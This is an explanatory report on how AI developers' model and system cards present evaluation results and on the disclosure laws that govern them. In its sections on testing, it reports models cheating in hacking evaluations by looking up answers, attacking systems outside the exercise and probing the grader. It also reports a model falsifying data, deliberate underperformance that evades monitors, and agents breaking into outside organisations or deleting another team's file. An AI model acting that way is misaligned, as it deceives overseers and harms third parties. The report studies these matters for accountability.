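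In the summer of 2026, SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, published two model cards that contain conflicting information about the same rivals. The company was called xAI until July, when it changed its name in connection with its takeover by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12. Both cards include CyberGym, in which a model tries to reproduce known software flaws, and SWE-Marathon, a set of programming tasks that can take hours.

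| Test | Model | July card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Grok 4.5 | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 81.8% |
| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| SWE-Marathon | Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 29.4% |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.0% | 48.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Fable 5 | 24.0% | 45.0% |

Grok 4.5 came first on both tests in July, but in August it was behind GPT-5.5 on CyberGym and had the lowest of eight scores on SWE-Marathon. Opus 4.8 scored zero because it refused to attempt the task, as SpaceXAI explained in a footnote. For the August card, SpaceXAI took its rivals' CyberGym scores from their own developers' cards where it could, because those results came from models without safeguards. It also switched to a newer version of SWE-Marathon, in which each rival worked with its own developer's software. SpaceXAI deserves credit for publishing the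 less flattering numbers a month later, but someone who read only the July card would have seen the claim that Grok 4.5 was "beating all other frontier models tested" at long tasks.

Grading rules matter as much as the choice of test. MASK tests whether a model will say things it doesn't believe when pressured. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 43% on MASK, and a year later the rate for Grok 4.6 was 1.9%. By then, xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The new rule may well be better, but readers can't tell how much of the drop came from a more honest model.

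The developer also decides whether a score is alarming. Grok 4.6 got 67.4% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and SpaceXAI concluded that the model was below its safety thresholds for biology. The card gives the scores, but the thresholds are in a separate framework. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as having reached its High threshold after the model took several tests, including a similar set of virology problems on which it scored 55.8%. Both companies may have followed their own rules correctly, but a reader who compared only their conclusions would get the wrong idea of which model is better at virology.

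### Could an outsider repeat the tests?

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published test results but often described their methods too briefly for anyone else to reproduce them. In the mental health section of the Grok 4.6 card, for example, SpaceXAI reports only that the model wrongly complied with 0.84% of self-harm prompts, up from 0.50% for Grok 4.5. The company doesn't say how many prompts it used, so readers can't tell whether the increase could be due to chance.

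The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, compared how eight developers described their tests for dangerous abilities in 2025. Anthropic spent 12 pages of its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on tests related to biological weapons, but it ran none on chemical weapons. OpenAI spent five pages on its mainly biological tests of GPT-5. Google covered biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons in three pages for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta wrote that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help someone plan an attack with such weapons, but it didn't disclose the tests' scope or method. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't mention any such tests. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported anything on research that could speed up AI development.

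Even a full description of a test isn't enough if the model has already seen the questions. A model that would normally score 60% but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test will score about 68%, and nobody outside the company will know that the extra eight points came from memorisation. No company in the Index adequately disclosed this overlap between training data and test questions. Some developers sensibly keep their questions private to avoid the problem, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

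Models that use the internet and other software can also find answers during the test. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this "solution contamination" when the agent gets information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (about 14%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, the lowest rate among the five models, according to a Chinese-language account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Some looked up solutions online, while others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer.

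AISI's staff read through the records of each run before publishing a score, to check that cheating hadn't affected it. They had to do this because asking the models or reading their written reasoning didn't always reveal cheating. A success rate in a system card is therefore more credible if the developer explains how it checked that the successes were real.

### What happens when a model notices the test?

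Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens tests of behaviour in particular, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer in the system card than it is in use.

OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra. In 9.6% of the replays, Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected it was being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced this suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. This is good evidence that voiced suspicion doesn't account for Astra's improvement.

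The 9.6% figure includes only suspicion that Astra wrote down. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than earlier models and can do much more without written reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. As a separate check on realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time. It would have done so half the time if the simulation were perfect, so the simulation was convincing but still distinguishable from real records in some cases.

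Apollo Research found more awareness in its own tests, which put Astra in six artificial situations designed to elicit deception or sabotage. Astra voiced awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one situation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned against taking this roughly 200-fold difference as a measure of Astra's honesty. It had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI included that warning in the card.

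Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, as may have happened in AISI's hacking exercises, where Astra often considered that the targets might be fake. OpenAI suggests treating results affected by such reasoning like results from a test the model saw in training. It separately counts cases where a model seems to act on its thoughts about the grader, which it calls "oversight gaming". Another language model judges this by reading the chain of thought, so the count also misses cases where the model doesn't write those thoughts down.

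Capability tests have a related weakness. A low score on a weapons test, for example, is reassuring only if the model did its best. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so without alerting monitors built to detect it. OpenAI hasn't reported Astra doing this unprompted.

### Results that change after publication

OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026, and corrected Astra's health scores on September 22 because it had run the tests with the wrong setting. The table now contains only the corrected scores. Anyone who had quoted the card before the correction could learn from the change log that the figures were wrong, but not by how much.

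On September 9, OpenAI had also revised the card's account of alignment. It removed a chart from the section on how Astra reasons about graders, added examples, and expanded its warnings about what the alignment tests can prove, including that finding no failures doesn't prove Astra is reliable outside those tests. These changes improved the card, but they came six days after release, when many of its eventual readers had probably already read it.

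SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card after five days. It corrected the results of three safety tests, covering hacking requests, self-harm and dishonesty, and one test of legal work. It too listed the corrections without giving the old values.

Corrections should not count against a developer, since one that never corrects its cards is more likely to be careless than to have made no errors. Corrections still cause a practical problem because the old number remains in news stories, comparison tables and customers' risk assessments. A log listing each old value next to the new one would solve most of this problem and take almost no effort.

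Scores for older models can also change. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its comparison figures may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at their launch. This is another reason not to compare scores across cards.

### Can readers compare the cards?

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the Free Systems newsletter on September 10, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to condense the evidence about each new model onto something the size of a Pokémon card. They gathered 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports, and counted about 476,000 words, or 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They give the average system card as 30,700 words. The 22 documents can average at most about 21,600 words, so the higher figure presumably leaves out the shorter ones that developers call model cards.

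Two releases can each include long tables of results and still have few results that can be compared directly. Developers often test different things. When they use the same test, one may give its model more time to reason, use different software or run only some of the tasks. Many older tests have also become so easy that the best models all score near the top, and each time a harder test replaces one, new models can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones.

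Campsie and colleagues incorrectly write that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. The Grok 4.5 card, a month older, has 22 pages and covers coding, hacking, biology, jailbreaks, child safety and self-harm. xAI had published four shorter cards before that: the Grok 4 card of August 2025, with seven pages before its references, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The last two reuse the refusal test from the Grok 4 card, which makes xAI's refusal scores easier to follow over time than those of developers who keep replacing their tests.

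Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found similar disorder in how developers arrange their documents. Across the documentation for five leading models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, they counted 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They recommend a common core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields. Omissions would then be obvious, but results from tests run in different ways still wouldn't be comparable.

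A developer's rating depends heavily on the checklist used. Mamirov and colleagues rated xAI among the most complete developers, at around 80%, while Wan and colleagues' Index gave it 14 out of 100 in the same year. Mamirov and colleagues gave the most weight to whether a developer covered topics such as jailbreaks and weapons, whereas many of the Index's questions are about data and computing power, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

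### Does a longer card tell readers more?

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. The Grok 4.6 card has about 40 pages, and the Grok 4.5 card has 22. OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page, which Free Systems puts at 28,000 words.

A system card's page count is a poor guide to how much safety evidence it contains, because many of the pages may cover other topics. SpaceXAI states that the Grok 4.6 card is mainly meant to describe what the model can do. The card devotes 21 pages, many of them taken up by bar charts, to coding, office work, engineering and similar abilities, and 11 to dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. Outside companies ran most of the coding and office tests, but SpaceXAI ran most of the safety tests itself. It says outside evaluators confirmed its findings on hacking, but doesn't name the evaluators or report their results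 there.

A very long card can bury something important, such as Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers. Researchers spotted that plan within hours, though, so a long card is unlikely to hide such things well as long as experts read it closely. Only a small number of people do that reading, and one of them, Mowshowitz (2026), tells his readers in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that he skips much of the material that has to be in the card in case something goes wrong but looks as expected.

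That routine material is useful because, if a model later causes harm, investigators can look up what the developer knew, which they couldn't do with a ten-page summary. A long record with a short, frank overview is probably best. OpenAI comes fairly close with Astra. In its seven-point overview, it admits that Astra's behaviour is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Cards that came late or not at all

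Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card for it on April 16. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Google's explanation is weak, since an experimental model that the public can use carries much the same risks as a finished one. OpenAI had a better case, because a developer needn't repeat every weapons test for a model less capable than one it has already examined. But the developer could publish a page explaining this, with the scores that show the new model is less capable. The Gemini card later grew, and the version the Future of Life Institute examined had at least 20 pages.

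xAI took longer to publish a card for Grok 4. It presented the model on July 9, 2025 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). Eight days later, Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the model still had no card. The card now online is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch, and xAI gives no reason in it for the delay.

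xAI's system card for Grok 4 contained information that would have been useful during the six weeks when the public could use the model but had no card. It reported that Grok 4, tested without safeguards, scored up to 71% on virology problems on which human experts averaged 22.1%, and that xAI had therefore added filters to block help with biological weapons.

A similar accusation in 2026 looks mistaken. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had released a second model in a row without a card. But the Grok 4.6 card is dated August 12, the day of the launch, and the Grok 4.5 card is dated earlier. The date on a card doesn't prove when it went online, so Forkast may have checked before SpaceXAI published the new one. A model that a developer uses only internally may have no card, as with the unreleased model in Anthropic's August Risk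 Report.

### Who checks the developers?

Laws that penalise false statements may deter a developer from inventing a result, but they do little to stop it from choosing tests that make its model look good. To catch that, someone outside the company has to see how it reached its conclusions. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4 and says they use their own methods. These tests are often short. Apollo, for example, had three days to test Astra.

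Both leading developers announced closer arrangements with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said that six people from METR now had access much like that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't stop METR from publishing. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

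OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI and each group agree in advance on what the group will examine. The groups publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a warning published two months after a model's release is of little use to someone deciding whether to adopt it.

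Redactions do less damage if the assessor tells readers how much is missing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, so readers know that someone outside the company has seen them. METR also read a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

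These reviews have had some effect. After one, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the content of its public report. The reviews don't always find serious problems. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but it also identified places that needed more analysis.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. It has examined DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement, which is much easier when anyone can download the weights.

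Brundage and colleagues want to turn such arrangements into a profession. They describe four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. The METR arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than a three-day test does, though much depends on what METR's staff can see.

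They also propose that an audit's conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, such as after a major model update. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and a separate body could withdraw their accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more demand for audits, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. Investors don't let companies certify their own accounts, and a developer has at least as much to gain from a good safety result as from a good balance sheet.

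### Do outside measurements agree with the cards?

The Astra card includes two tests of resistance to prompt injection, one by OpenAI and one by the security company Gray Swan. On OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18 on the first test and about three on the second.

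Some of the gap arises because OpenAI averaged over single attacks, whereas Gray Swan counted a failure if any of 15 attempts worked. The attacks also differed, as OpenAI used GPT-Red, which Astra had already been trained against. Both results show real progress, but the smaller improvement is probably a better guide for a business whose software reads email from strangers, since strangers can try more than once.

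Gray Swan began publishing its own comparisons on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a model had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

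The Grok result contrasts with SpaceXAI's account of an earlier model. In the July card, SpaceXAI reported a test of whether models claim to have done work they never did. Grok 4.5 came first with 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 65% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 59%. The August card has no section on this test.

Both measurements could be accurate. Grok 4.7 is a later model, and its training may have changed its behaviour. A model can also cheat and then report truthfully what it did, which would count against it on Gray Swan's test but not on SpaceXAI's. SpaceXAI also chose its own test and knew how its model had performed by the time it decided what to publish, while Gray Swan ran the same scenarios on 20 models.

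Gray Swan isn't a perfectly neutral judge, since it has also tested models in collaboration with OpenAI. It keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether its definition of cheating is fair. Even so, no plausible change to the definition would close the gap between scores of 4% and 50%. The order at the top is much less certain, because a model that always cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios would score 4%.

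## What does the law require developers to disclose?

No law in force requires a system card by name, but California requires the largest developers to publish some of what a card usually contains and lets them use a card to do so. The European Union can obtain far more information about each model, but most of it never becomes public.

### Promises before the laws

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI published the GPT-4 card, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the best then available. Each report was to cover the company's safety tests, the model's serious limitations, the results of adversarial testing, and societal risks such as unfairness and bias. A company could withhold results on dangerous capabilities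 if publishing them would be irresponsible.

At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks by the next summit in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they applied these frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They agreed to share more detail with trusted parties, such as their own governments.

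Nobody could enforce either set of promises. Google had signed both and xAI had signed the Seoul one, yet in 2025 each company released a leading model weeks before publishing its card. The 2023 promise did, however, include publishing tests for bias, which none of the laws since passed in the European Union, California and New York requires of developers of general-purpose models.

### What the EU collects and what it makes public

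The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* page marks every change the Omnibus made and shows none to the article that sets out the duties for general-purpose models.

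Article 53 requires developers to publish only a summary of training content, which is the form OpenAI filled in for GPT-6 Astra. They must also give businesses that build on a model an account of its abilities and limitations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request a technical file, which it must keep confidential.

That file contains much of what developers leave out of their cards. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, it must include:

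- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the origin of the training data and how the developer obtained and selected it;
- the computing used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption.

If a model has "systemic risk", the developer must add its evaluation results and describe any red teaming. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Some open-weight developers don't have to prepare the file or the documents for businesses unless their model has systemic risk, but they must publish a training summary in either case.

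Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act doesn't require them to publish the risk assessment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to a rule on system cards, but it is voluntary. Developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and of their reports on each model, with high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

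The promise has wide exceptions. It applies only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and developers need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Signatories may also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. In AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories agree only to consider whether they could publish some of the technical file.

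OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only and doesn't list Meta. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or supplies a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

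### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission couldn't use these powers until August 2, 2026. It describes informal talks with developers about compliance as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

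Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's requests to AI developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology. She didn't say which companies had received them. In September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told OpenAI and its competitors to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

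In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, even though the two publish some of the longest system cards in the industry.

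Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One reason for doubt is that both happened during tests, while the Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the market. But Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, so the Commission has a reasonable case if the developer already sells the model, or an earlier version of it, in Europe.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, the public may learn little. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. The developer sends its answer to the Commission, which keeps any trade secrets in it confidential.

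### California's law on frontier risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, comes closest to requiring system cards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text.

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a short report before or when they release the model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

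A "large" developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It must publish the framework, comply with it, and explain any important change within 30 days. Putting all this in a system card satisfies the law. xAI's six-week delay in publishing Grok 4's system card would be a breach today if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations.

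Outsiders often can't check that condition, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Bad advice about self-harm falls outside this definition, however many people receive it, because the injuries would occur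 in separate incidents.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised totals from 2027.

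An agent that breaks into another company's computers would not necessarily count as a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The EU Code is stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in.

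SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In Seoul, companies had agreed to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society, which SB 53 doesn't require.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. An early version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company of about that size is 3%.

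In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that it had not put in place. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods.

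SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so a precise promise carries more legal risk for a company than a vague one. An outside group can point out an apparent breach, but only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### California's law on training data

AB 2013 is much broader. It covers any generative AI system, or substantial modification of one, that a developer has released to Californians since January 1, 2022, whether free or paid and regardless of the developer's size or the computing used. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and is meant to help consumers compare competing systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025).

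AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) contains the current wording of California's training data law. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that addresses twelve points. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no redaction clause like the one in SB 53. It also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

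xAI sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. The First Amendment claim is that the state may not force a company to speak. The Fifth bars the government from taking property without compensation, and a trade secret is a kind of property that publication destroys. The Fourteenth guarantees due process, which a law can violate if it is too vague to follow.

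On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The ruling does not establish that the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026).

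Much of the free-speech argument depends on whether a training summary is commercial speech, which American courts protect less than political or artistic speech. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that facts which help consumers choose a product are "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, took the state's side. It argued in a brief, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that transparency laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

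The trade-secret claim is harder to judge. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, describes xAI as claiming secrecy even for material it obtained from others (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). That claim has some basis, because a company's choice of data can be a valuable secret even if each source is public. But the law requires only a summary and accepts approximate sizes. Ervin Cohen & Jessup, a law firm, explains that legislators replaced an earlier demand for a "description of each dataset" because they recognised that a developer's selection might be proprietary.

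The more loosely the courts read the twelve points, the weaker xAI's claim against California becomes, but the less consumers learn. If a bare list of sources is enough, a developer reveals hardly any secrets, and a novelist reading the list won't learn much. CAIDP expected the appeal court to rule by the end of 2026 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply.

### New York and Washington

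New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, because she thought the original imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They bring the law closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

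Large frontier developers again have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm Davis Polk says developers will also have to file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. Hochul's office said those reports are due within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the state may eventually require more than California does.

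SB 53 has no federal counterpart, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 11, 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order doesn't by itself repeal any state law, so developers must still comply with SB 53 and AB 2013 unless a court or Congress intervenes.

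Another executive order, in June 2026, set out a voluntary arrangement under which federal officials can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. What the officials find might lead a developer to fix a dangerous fault, but the arrangement doesn't require anyone to tell the public about it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement itself.

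### What can a developer still leave out?

The table compares what a system card usually contains with what the European and Californian rules require. "On request" means the developer must give the information to the authorities if they ask, but need not publish it.

| Content | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 and AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risk | Public summary from Code signatories, with exceptions; details on request | Public summary from large developers |
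| Safeguards against those risks | Public summary from Code signatories, with exceptions; details on request | Public, from large developers |
| Role of outside evaluators | No specific duty to publish | Public, from large developers |
| Intended uses and restrictions | On request; also to businesses building on the model | Public, from frontier developers |
| Training data | Public summary | Public summary |
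| Parameter count and architecture | On request | Not required |
| Training compute and energy use | On request | Not required |
| Bias | Methods for detecting bias in data, on request | Not required |
| Self-harm and wrong health advice | Evaluation results, on request | Not required |
| Effects on jobs | No specific duty | Not required |
| Pay of data workers | No specific duty | Not required |

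A developer can therefore obey all these laws and publish nothing about its model's size, how much energy training used, whether the model treats groups unequally, or how it responds to a suicidal teenager. European regulators can still obtain several of these details, but neither Californian law gives the state a right to ask for a parameter count.

Saying nothing is also legally safer for developers than giving a bad explanation. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might break this rule by selectively reporting its weapons tests, but would not break it by leaving out its bias tests.

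### Do mandates produce boilerplate or set a floor?

Critics of disclosure laws expect companies to fill their disclosures with standard phrases. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written for an imaginary developer. It marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53, and leaves placeholders such as "[Add justification for chosen trigger points.]" A developer could fill these in and have a respectable-looking document before it had trained a model, though METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable.

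Some real disclosures already have this problem, such as the categories of website OpenAI listed in Astra's training summary. Legal duties can make it worse, because a lawyer who must approve every sentence will prefer sentences that could never turn out to be false.

Supporters reply that voluntary reporting had failed to give the public consistent information. The California legislature made this point in SB 53, finding that major developers published frameworks as good practice but that "not all developers" reported enough to protect the public. A legal minimum also removes the disadvantage of being the only company to admit a weakness.

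The training summaries that the EU requires offer some evidence for this view. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could not find summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, but all four have since published some.

The law could also lead companies to disclose only the minimum it requires. Leading developers haven't done this so far. Anthropic published its 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five months after SB 53 took effect, and hardly any of those pages were needed to comply.

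Both sides are partly right, because the laws are better at making developers publish something on time than at making it informative. Companies can most easily respond with boilerplate when a law requires them to describe their "approach", as SB 53 does for safety frameworks. This is much harder when the question has a definite answer, such as the ten largest websites in a crawl, the number of prompts in a test or the range into which training compute falls. Legislators who want more informative cards could add a few such questions without making the cards longer.

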